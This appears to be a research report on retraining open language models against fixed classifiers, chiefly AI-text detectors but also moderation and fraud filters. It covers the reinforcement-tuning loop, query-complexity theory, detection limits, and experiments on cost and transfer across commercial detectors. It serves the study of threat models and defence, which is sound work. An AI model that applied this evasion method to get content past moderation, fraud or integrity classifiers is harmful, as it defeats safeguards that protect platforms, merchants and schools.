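# Training small open models to get past fixed classifiers: cost, transfer and what it means for threat models

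## What a fixed classifier is and how a model can be trained against one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Spam filters, content-moderation systems, payment-fraud detectors and detectors of AI-written text are all classifiers that ultimately sort inputs into two classes, "block" and "allow". Many operators deploy a classifier and then leave its parameters and cut-off unchanged for weeks or months. During that time it is a fixed classifier, and anyone who can submit inputs and see the results can work out a good deal about what gets through.

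An attacker can hand that work to a language model. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and the small ones (up to about 10 billion parameters) fit on a single graphics card. If the attacker uses the classifier's results as a training signal, the model's outputs shift towards those the classifier lets through. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. More recently, it has become possible for one person to retrain a model that writes fluently and takes far fewer training operations than the compute thresholds at which some AI laws begin to apply.

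### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. Radar, the payment company Stripe's fraud detector, scores payments from 0 to 99, according to its manual, *Transaction risk prevention*. By default it blocks payments that score 75 or above and lets those from 65 to 74 through as "elevated risk", which some merchants then review by hand. OpenAI's free moderation classifier for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen kinds of harmful content, plus a single yes-or-no flag. Turnitin's AI-writing detector, sold to schools and universities, scores each sentence between 0 and 1, labels those above a threshold as AI-written, and shows the instructor what percentage of the document they make up.

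A great deal hangs on where the threshold sits. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a table of false-positive rates, meaning the share of good inputs (here, human texts) that a detector wrongly flags. For one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 cuts that rate from 47.3% to 1.7%, with no change to the detector itself. Developers therefore often start from the error rate they can live with and work backwards. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas, ran the detector on 80,000 human documents and put the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. (Even then, a threshold that gives 1% on one kind of human writing may give something else on another, so the paper measures the rate afresh in each test.)

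False-positive rates are kept this low partly because bad inputs are rare. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of Radar from about 2023, puts fraud at roughly 1 payment in 1,000 and the share of legitimate payments that Radar wrongly blocks at 0.1%. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones, and Radar would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would block about ten legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, even if it caught all the fraud.

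Universities face the same problem, because they do not know how many of their students use AI. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* on AI detection cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues (2026) for a detector that catches 90% of AI text and has a 1% false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how common AI papers are. (It reaches 50% when about 1 paper in 90 is AI-written, and 95% when somewhat more than 1 in 6 is.) *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vanderbilt University turned off its detector over a 1% false-positive rate.

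The volume of posts also matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. A rate of 0.1% on a hundred billion posts would mean a hundred million mistakes. In *False Positive Volume*, Meta gives lost trust and frustrated users as the reason for counting such mistakes.

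Operators who set a high threshold to limit false positives miss more bad inputs. Turnitin openly accepts that a document it marks as 50% AI-written could contain as much as 65% AI writing. An attacker can also get a suspicious-looking input through if it scores just below the threshold.

Other systems put more weight on catching bad items or leave uncertain cases undecided. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a filter for low-quality content whose threshold limits the number of bad items missed. Everything above the threshold goes to human reviewers, so a false alarm takes some of their time but doesn't remove a user's post. *SIRF* (2026) reports that an industrial risk-control model is used for automatic action only on cases it scores as clearly bad or clearly good, while an older system handles the undecided middle group. Against designs like these, a lower score does not always determine the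 outcome.

### Two ways to measure a detector

Studies of evasion mostly report two numbers. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of bad inputs that a classifier catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1 good input in 100. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that the classifier scores a random bad input above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

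Suppose four human essays score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two AI essays score 0.5 and 0.9. That makes eight pairs of one AI and one human essay. The AI essay at 0.9 outscores all four human essays and the one at 0.5 outscores three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

A classifier can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate at 1% false positives. Suppose 98 of 100 human essays score below 0.5 and the other two score 0.96 and 0.97, while ten AI essays all score between 0.5 and 0.95. Each AI essay outscores 98 of the 100 human essays, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only one human essay must be above 0.96, and no AI essay scores that high, so the detection rate at 1% false positives is zero.

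This happens with real detectors as well. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-text detectors, reports the detection rate first because some detectors keep a fair AUROC while catching almost nothing at low false-positive rates. When Nicks and colleagues tuned a small chat model against the commercial detector Originality, the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 89% to 23%, while the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.71, which still suggests a partly working detector. The evasion rate (the share of attacking inputs that get through) therefore rose from 11% to 77%.

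An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector does worse than chance, because it tends to rank the attacker's texts as more human than human writing. A detection rate "at 1%" assumes that the detector's threshold flags 1% of human text, so careful studies check the threshold on human text that they did not use to set it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) did this for nine detectors and found that the thresholds flagged 1.1% of untouched human documents on one benchmark and 0.9% on another.

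### Why many classifiers change slowly

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, dated 2 June 2026, describes a moderation model released some 20 months earlier, on 26 September 2024. The model's page, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, lists no other version and presents locking a version as a way to keep behaviour consistent. Customers have reason to want this because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that anyone who has built rules on its scores may then have to recalibrate them.

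Testing slows classifier updates further. Turnitin, which last changed its English model in October 2026, runs every update on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT to confirm that false positives stay under 1%. In US banking, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026, describes validation as generally happening before a model's first use. The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it gives an idea of how quickly banks can put models into use. *ChequeMark* (2026) presents a model for spotting fraudulent business deposits that had no retraining pipeline, and recommends that retraining follow the bank's approval processes.

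Operators who retrain their classifiers commonly do so on a schedule, according to *When to Retrain* (2026), and the old model stays in use until the new one is live.

Some operators retrain their classifiers often. In a company announcement carried some years ago by Finextra, *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, Stripe said that it trained and evaluated new fraud models daily. Assuming that a classifier is fixed is therefore reasonable for OpenAI's moderation model but doubtful for Radar. However, an attacker who can finish training in a day needs the classifier to stay unchanged only for that day and for as long afterwards as the results are worth using.

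### The training loop

The model produces a batch of outputs, the attacker runs them through the classifier, and a training step makes the outputs that passed (or scored well) more likely. The attacker then repeats the process. This is reinforcement tuning, the same family of methods that developers use to make chatbots helpful, with the classifier in place of the human judge. The attacker does not need to know how the classifier works inside. Nicks and colleagues point out that this approach is economical because the attacker does the search once, during training, and the model's ordinary outputs tend to pass from then on.

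If passing were all that counted, the model could drift towards anything that passes, gibberish included. The standard objective therefore ties the tuned model to the original one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the tuned one, and $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model close to the original.

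The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it by calculus. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each output gives $r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the total at 1, and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a shorter argument, which also shows that there is no other optimum. The objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. None of this is peculiar to language models. *Exponential families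 from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists had it by 2007, and that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Each output's new probability is its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs pass at first, and that a passing output earns a reward of 1 and a blocked output earns 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is $e^{2}\approx7.39$ for passing outputs and 1 for blocked ones. The passing outputs then have a total weight of $0.05\times7.39=0.369$, compared with 0.95 for the blocked outputs, so their share rises to $0.369/1.319$, or 28%.

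| β | Multiplier for outputs that pass | Share that passes | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 28.0% | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 88.7% | 2.31 |

Training of this kind amplifies what the model already sometimes does. Multiply zero by 148 and it is still zero. An output type that the original model produces once in a million tries would, at $\beta=0.2$, turn up about once in 6,700. The starting pass rate therefore matters a lot, and an attack that works on a classifier which already lets 5% through may get nowhere against one that lets through almost nothing. (Real training only approximates the formula, so these are figures for an ideal optimiser.)

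The formula also shows why output quality can fall. Every passing output gets the same multiplier, whether it passes because it reads well or because it is garbled in a way that makes the classifier err. With a weak tie to the original model, the multiplier becomes so large that garbled outputs that pass can dominate, even if the original model almost never wrote them. Nicks and colleagues saw this when they tuned a model with 7 billion parameters against the detector GPTZero. With their weakest tie, the model wrote nonsense, and its perplexity on human text (a measure of how badly it predicts real writing) rose from 8.7 to 29.8.

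The trade-off was more gradual against another detector, a large model from OpenAI. With the weakest tie, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.28, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the tuned model's text to the original's only 41% of the time. With the strongest tie, the AUROC fell only to 0.71, and GPT-4 preferred the tuned text 55% of the time. Human raters, however, preferred the original's text by about the same margin, so it is safer to assume that evasion slightly reduces quality even under a strong tie.

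### What the attacker can see

The reward in the training loop depends on what the classifier returns. NIST distinguishes between attackers who obtain scores, attackers who obtain only the final verdict, and attackers who prepare an attack on a different model and transfer it.

Scores are the most useful because they also rank the blocked outputs. At a threshold of 0.9, an output that scores 0.93 is still blocked, but it is closer to passing than one that scores 0.99, so training can favour it. OpenAI's moderation classifier gives any developer access to its scores.

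An attacker who sees only a classifier's verdicts can't tell which blocked outputs came closer to passing. Someone paying with a stolen card is in roughly this position, because Stripe shows the risk score to the merchant and the payer learns only whether the payment went through. The lack of scores is not a great obstacle if 5% of outputs pass. But if 1 in 100,000 passes, an attacker who submits 10,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing none pass, in which case there are no successes for training to reinforce. For some simple classifiers, though, theorists have proved that verdicts are enough.

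An attacker who cannot query the target classifier must train against a surrogate, a stand-in classifier, and hope for transfer, meaning success against a classifier that was not used in training. A student facing Turnitin is usually in this position, since only instructors and administrators can see the result. Anyone can download an open-source detector, however, and query it privately as often as they like. Results from that setting are weak evidence by themselves about a target that the attacker cannot query.

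### Three different goals

Studies of "evasion" also differ in what the attacker wants, and success at one goal is weak evidence about another.

The least restrictive goal, which Nicks and colleagues worked on, is to produce text that a detector classifies as human-written. The text can say anything as long as it is fluent. A language model's ordinary outputs already get a range of scores from a detector, so training has plenty of variation to amplify.

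Getting a harmful message past a moderation or phishing filter is harder, because the output must pass and still mean what the attacker wants. A model rewarded only for passing can succeed by writing something harmless. NIST notes that attacks on text have to respect its meaning, and that in computer security a modified program or modified network traffic must still function; methods that researchers borrowed from image attacks often produced inputs that could not exist in practice. In the worked example, suppose that only one in five of the passing outputs keeps its harmful meaning. At $\beta=0.5$ the pass rate rises to 28%, but only 5.6% of outputs both pass and keep their harmful meaning, so a study that reported only the pass rate would overstate the attack's success fivefold.

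Stripe tells merchants that a payment scoring below 75 on Radar may still face an extra authentication step, and the customer's bank may decline it, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a fraudulent payment will go through. According to Stripe, the score draws on more than 1,000 characteristics of the transaction. Few of them are text. A language model can write an email that persuades someone to give up their card number, but better wording doesn't change how many other cards have already been used from the same IP address.

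## What can be proved about evading a classifier that does not change

An attacker who sees only verdicts can always keep guessing. What matters is how many guesses it takes to find an input that passes and is still worth sending. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Their attacker has an ideal input that the classifier blocks, such as the spam email that makes the best sales pitch. The attacker also has one input that passes, and can submit others and see the verdicts. Every departure from the ideal input has a cost:

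$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^{*}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the input's $i$-th feature (say, whether a certain word appears), $x_i^{*}$ is its value in the ideal input, and $a_i$ is how much the attacker loses by changing it. A spammer would lose more by deleting the product's name from an email than by deleting most other words. In card fraud, the loss might be the purchases that a thief gives up to look less suspicious.

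The attacker wants the input that passes with the smallest loss to the attacker, or one whose loss is within a fixed factor of the smallest. The problem counts as easy if the number of queries needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features (polynomially), and as hard if it grows exponentially.

### Easy and hard cases

Linear classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as many spam filters did in 2005. If the features vary continuously, evasion is easy. The attacker's best plan is to change only the feature that lowers the total most per unit of cost, which requires only good estimates of the weights. Yes-or-no features are harder because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker can't keep changing one feature until the input passes. With such features, determining whether a given feature ever affects the result is NP-complete,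 so no efficient general method is known. Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that, if all changes have the same cost, an attacker can efficiently find a passing input whose cost is at most twice the minimum.

For some classifiers, it is hard to find the allowed input that suits the attacker best. Suppose a classifier with $n$ yes-or-no features allows exactly two inputs, and the attacker knows only the less suitable one. Finding the other is like guessing a password, because every wrong guess gets the same answer and there are $2^n$ combinations to try (about a billion for 30 features).

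Lowd and Meek also tried their method on two linear spam filters, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, disguising one email took a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the smallest change that would have worked. These figures exclude runs in which the search never started, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. But Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and thought that an attacker who knew the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

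### Convex regions

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the easy case to classifiers for which either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex. The result also covers an anomaly detector that allows everything within a fixed distance of typical behaviour, because its allowed region is a ball, which is convex.

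The proof for a convex blocked region uses the cost formula above, under which the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the ideal input. The diamond has two corners per feature, and each differs from the ideal input only in that feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, then by convexity it blocks the whole diamond, so evasion must cost more than $C$. If any corner passes, evasion costs at most $C$. By testing the corners, the attacker learns whether $C$ is too low, and can close in on the minimum cost by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

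With $D$ features and $L$ rounds of halving, this takes at most $2DL$ queries. Suppose there are 1,000 features, the attacker initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,024, and an answer within 10% of the minimum is good enough. Seven rounds are then enough, so the attack takes at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than $D$ queries.

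Evasion needs only one good point, so the attacker never reconstructs the boundary between the two regions. Reconstruction would take many more queries, and the number can be exponential for a general convex boundary.

A polynomial number of queries can still be far too many to be practical. When the allowed region is the convex one, the number of queries in Nelson and colleagues' method grows roughly as $D^5$, where $D$ is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of $10^{15}$ queries, more than any real service would answer.

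The number of queries needed also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the measure is straight-line distance instead of a weighted sum of changes, and the blocked region is convex, the worst-case number is exponential. By their formula, getting within 10% of the minimum distance with 100 features can take more than $10^{37}$ queries. An attacker who will accept slightly more than ten times the minimum distance needs only a modest number.

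All of this assumes the classifier is fixed and deterministic. The halving argument relies on earlier answers staying true. If the classifier changes during the search, a cost the attacker has ruled out may become feasible, and an input that passed may stop passing. Nelson and colleagues left open whether the search could work against a classifier that learns while the attacker queries it.

These results also assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of them. In practice, each query has to be an actual email or payment, and many combinations of features don't correspond to either. Most modern text classifiers are also neural networks, which are not guaranteed to have a convex region on either side of the decision boundary.

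In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) dropped the convexity condition. They proved that if the defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, the attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it by running the same kind of learning algorithm on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. This result is of limited use to an attacker because the copy is accurate on average over ordinary inputs, while the attacker cares about unusual ones. If the two inputs allowed by the classifier with the password are rare, a copy that blocks everything agrees with that classifier almost perfectly but doesn't help the attacker get anything through.

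### Boundaries that take more queries to learn

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker would need, even with unlimited computing power. Their attacker knows the task, the distribution of the data and the learning algorithm, but not the defender's training examples. The attacker queries the classifier, then chooses how to alter inputs. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

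The argument is a counting one. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a fraction $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the plans together then cover at most a fraction $2^q s$, so an attacker who wants to fail with probability no more than $\kappa$ needs

$$q\;\ge\;\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

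The logarithm makes this a weak defence unless $s$ is extremely small. If the best plan works on only one in a million possible classifiers, the formula guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 99% success rate. To guarantee at least 1,000 queries, $s$ must be around $2^{-1000}$.

A classifier whose boundary varies from place to place can take many queries to evade. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary in one place depends only on the examples nearby, and what an attacker learns there is of little use elsewhere. For a simple two-dimensional task, Głuch and Urbanke proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. They conjecture that something similar holds in higher dimensions. They also suspect that linear classifiers and neural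 networks, which include most of the classifiers relevant to this report, might be far less secure.

Głuch and Urbanke's result is consistent with that of Nelson and colleagues, whose lower bound also rises with the number of features. The two results also count different things. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker wants a plan that works across many inputs, while someone with a single email to deliver may need far fewer queries. The protection comes entirely from what the attacker doesn't know. If the training set is public and the training is deterministic, the attacker can rebuild the classifier without any queries.

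### When the defender moves too

Game theory drops the assumption that the defender sits still. In Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), an attacker picks a pattern of behaviour $v$ while the defender picks a classifier, and neither sees the other's choice first. The payoffs are

$$U^A=R(v)-c_d\,[v\text{ flagged}]$$

$$U^D=-U^A-\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,F$$

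$R(v)$ is what the attack earns, and $c_d$ is the future earnings the attacker loses if detected. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier flags $v$ and 0 if not. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus the cost of false alarms. Here $p$ is the share of users who are attackers, $c_{fa}$ is the cost of one false alarm, and $F$ is the false-positive rate.

Suppose that 10% of the developers in an app store are attackers. An attacker gains 5 from an aggressive malicious app and 2 from a mild one, and loses 6 if the app is detected. The defender loses 1 for each false alarm. Of the honest apps, 20% look aggressive and 80% look mild.

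| Defender's policy | Attacker's best reply | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Aggressive | 5 | −5 |
| Always flag aggressive apps | Mild | 2 | −3.8 |
| Flag aggressive apps half the time | Either | 2 | −2.9 |
| Flag everything | Aggressive | −1 | −8 |

No fixed policy is stable. If the defender flags nothing, attackers use aggressive apps, and flagging those becomes worthwhile. If the defender always flags aggressive apps, attackers switch to mild ones, and the defender raises false alarms without catching anyone. Flagging half the aggressive apps at random makes the two kinds of attack equally profitable ($5-6\times0.5=2$) and halves the false alarms. The defender doesn't need to keep the odds secret here, because an attacker who knows them still can't earn more than 2.

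Dritsoula and colleagues proved that this holds generally in their model. The defender loses nothing by choosing only among classifiers that flag every pattern worth more than some threshold to the attacker, and usually has to pick that threshold at random. With 20 possible patterns, this leaves 21 classifiers to consider instead of about a million. The attacker imitates normal users, but uses only the patterns most valuable to the attacker.

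As the paper says, the model does not fit spam, because its attacker keeps the reward even after detection, while a blocked email earns nothing. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) allows any payoffs for detected and undetected attacks, and lets the defender be unsure of the attacker's goal. This version suits bank fraud better. Stable solutions still require both sides to randomise.

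The case for randomising is weaker when the defender has only two similar classifiers to switch between. Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who uses one classifier with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. The attacker's best copy of this mixture errs on a share $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$ of inputs, where $\Delta$ is the share on which the two classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, an even split gives the attacker an error of only 5%, and two well-trained classifiers may disagree on much less. An even split was best against targeted attacks, but using the more accurate classifier all the time was typically best against indiscriminate ones.

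### The limit on detecting AI text

For AI-text detectors there is a limit of another kind, which applies to every detector at once, including ones that nobody has built. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, expressed it through the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. If some test flags 30% of machine texts and 10% of human ones, TV is at least 0.2. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The theorem is

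$$\text{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The proof starts from the definition of TV, which implies that a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate $x$ by at most TV. The detection rate is therefore at most $x+\text{TV}$ or 1, whichever is smaller. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, so it is at most the area under this ceiling. The sloping part of the ceiling contributes $\frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2}+\text{TV}(1-\text{TV})$ and the flat part contributes TV, which together give the formula.

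At TV = 0.2 the limit is $0.5+0.2-0.02=0.68$. By the same reasoning, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI text. It can catch 90% at that false-positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two distributions. The claim that detection will get harder as models improve also assumes that better models lower TV, and the evidence for that is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV fell with model size in a toy language and in the GPT-2 family. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Because grouping words can only hide differences, the true distances may be much larger.

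*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector may have more than one text to examine. Unless the two distributions are identical, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent texts from the same source grows. If TV is 0.2 for one text, a standard inequality puts it above 0.98 for 200 texts, and the best possible detector would then have an AUROC of at least 0.99. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. Both theorems are correct, and which one matters depends on how many texts are available. A platform can examine everything an account has posted, but a teacher may have only one essay.

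Attackers who train against a fixed detector don't need a small TV. When Nicks and colleagues tuned a model against OpenAI's large detector, with their weakest constraint on departing from the original model, AUROC fell to 0.28. Reversing that detector's scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, which by the formula requires a TV of at least 0.25. So the tuned text was still measurably different from human text. The attack worked because the detector relied on the wrong differences, and a retrained detector might have caught it.

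### Why the limit does not cover fraud or harmful content

A student who passes off AI text as their own still gets what they want if the text is indistinguishable from human writing, with a total variation distance (TV) of zero between the two distributions. A phisher can't reduce TV to zero and still succeed, because an email drawn from the distribution of harmless emails would be harmless.

Suppose that 95% of an attacker's messages must be harmful for the attack to be worthwhile, and that 0.1% of legitimate messages would count as harmful by the same standard. Harmful messages then have a probability of 0.95 under the attacker's distribution and 0.001 under the legitimate one, so TV is, by definition, at least 0.949. The upper limit on AUROC is therefore at least 0.998, which is so close to 1 that the theorem, though still true, guarantees the attacker practically nothing.

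This does not prove that a good filter exists, because the calculation assumes that the harm shows in the classifier's input, and sometimes it doesn't. A fake invoice can match a real one word for word except for the account number. A classifier given only the wording receives the same input for both, and TV measured on the wording alone can be small. How far an attacker can get therefore depends on how much of the harm shows in the input, which differs between a request for bomb-making instructions and a payment with a stolen card.

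### What is left to measure

The theorems cover only the number of queries, not how practical it is to make them. Lowd and Meek's median of 119,000 queries is easy to reach when the detector runs on the attacker's own computer. Through an account that allows 1,000 queries a day, it would take about four months, and the filter may have changed by then. If each query is an attempted payment with a stolen card, the attacker will run out of cards before reaching that number. These results also don't establish how many queries it takes to tune a language model.

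The theory accounts for loss of quality only through a cost function that someone has to define. Counting changed words is convenient for proofs, but a spam email with ten changed words may sell as well as the original or not at all, and only readers' responses can show which.

Transfer is the largest gap, because the query results apply only to the classifier that the attacker queried. Two detectors could agree on 99% of ordinary essays but disagree on nearly every essay that a tuned model writes. The only way to find out whether the model also gets past the second detector is to run its essays through that detector.

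## Experiments on AI-text detectors that the attacker can query

Researchers have run this kind of test on AI-text detectors more than on any other classifier, mainly because detectors are easy to access. Many return a score as well as a verdict, which provides more information for training, and their makers sell access openly. Originality's *API Documentation and Guide* describes a paid plan that allows 500 requests a minute. The company's launch announcement for its latest detector, *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max*, lists prices from one cent per 100 words. At those rates, scoring 10,000 passages of 100 words would take 20 minutes and cost $100.

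Researchers can also test a text detector without committing a crime. They only have to submit text, whereas testing a live fraud detector means attempting a fraudulent payment or getting the operator to cooperate. A vendor's terms may still restrict what customers do with the scores. The text detector's results are easy to check because the researcher knows which texts a model wrote.

### A day of training against an open detector

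Most later work starts from experiments that Nicks and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They had Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, continue snippets of web pages, and tuned it on a detector's scores. Their main target was a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, built on the language model RoBERTa. Less than a day of training cut the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, while Llama 2's perplexity on human text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0.

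The target detector was weak, though. OpenAI had built it to recognise GPT-2, a far cruder model than Llama 2, and an AUROC of 0.84 is mediocre. It looks even weaker next to today's commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared an open RoBERTa detector with three commercial ones. The open detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, depending on the genre, while the best commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no errors.

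The texts were also short, at about 120 tokens (roughly 90 words), which gives detectors less evidence. Chicago Booth's account of Jabarian and Imas's study reports that all three commercial detectors lost accuracy below 50 words. Nicks and colleagues therefore repeated the test with passages about twice as long. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the untuned model but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the tuned one, so the attack still worked against this detector on longer texts.

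The effect was stronger on essays. When the researchers tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on essays, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.26. When they tuned another copy on general requests, without essay-specific training, the AUROC on essays still fell to 0.43. An attacker may therefore not need to train separately for each kind of writing.

The theorems on evasion left open how many queries it takes to tune a language model. Nicks and colleagues trained five versions of a model on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs of texts, with two queries per pair. 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 queries, were enough to meaningfully lower the RoBERTa detector's AUROC. More data mostly lowered it further, while perplexity went up and down without a clear pattern. With a full dictionary, Lowd and Meek's method typically took more than ten times as many queries to disguise a single spam email. Their task was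 harder in one respect, because they wanted nearly the smallest possible change to a particular message. However, the tuned model can keep producing new texts without more queries.

Nicks and colleagues say that this many queries typically costs less than $150 at commercial prices. That figure is a little low as an estimate of the cost of getting past a commercial detector, because it combines commercial prices with the number of queries that worked on an old, open detector. For the commercial detectors, they collected up to 10,000 pairs (20,000 queries), with mixed results.

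In the paper's GPTZero experiment, loosening the model's tie to the original ruined the text but helped the attacker very little. The model with the strongest tie wrote readable text and already lowered GPTZero's AUROC to 0.16, while the model with the weakest tie wrote nonsense and lowered it only to 0.06. These AUROCs are hard to reconcile with the paper's main comparison, which reports 0.57 for a GPTZero-tuned model with the same perplexity (9.5) as the strongest-tie model. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so the general pattern that a looser tie gives worse text is more reliable than the exact numbers.

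For models tied reasonably closely to the original, quality fell noticeably but not dramatically. Human raters compared 182 pairs of passages, each with one passage from the original model and one from a model tuned against the Originality detector. They chose the original model's passage 61% of the time, and the two raters assigned to each pair disagreed on 40% of pairs.

### Does tuning against one detector help with the others?

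Nicks and colleagues also tested each tuned model against all the detectors in the same group. The table gives the AUROCs for the commercial detectors and the open RoBERTa detector. A lower AUROC is better for the attacker.

| Model | RoBERTa (open) | GPTZero | Winston | Originality | Sapling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tuned against RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
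| Tuned against GPTZero | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Tuned against Winston | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tuned against Originality | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Tuned against Sapling | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The most worrying result for a detector company is that tuning against the free RoBERTa detector, without querying Originality, lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69. Tuning against Originality itself lowered it only slightly further, to 0.62. This is probably because Originality also used a model similar to RoBERTa.

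In a separate comparison, evasion also carried over from one open detector to a related one. DetectGPT and DetectLLM both measure how a text's probability changes after slight rewording. Tuning against DetectGPT lowered DetectLLM's score from 0.82 to 0.54, but the score of the RoBERTa detector, which works differently, rose from 0.84 to 0.87. Tuning against RoBERTa left DetectGPT's score unchanged at 0.81.

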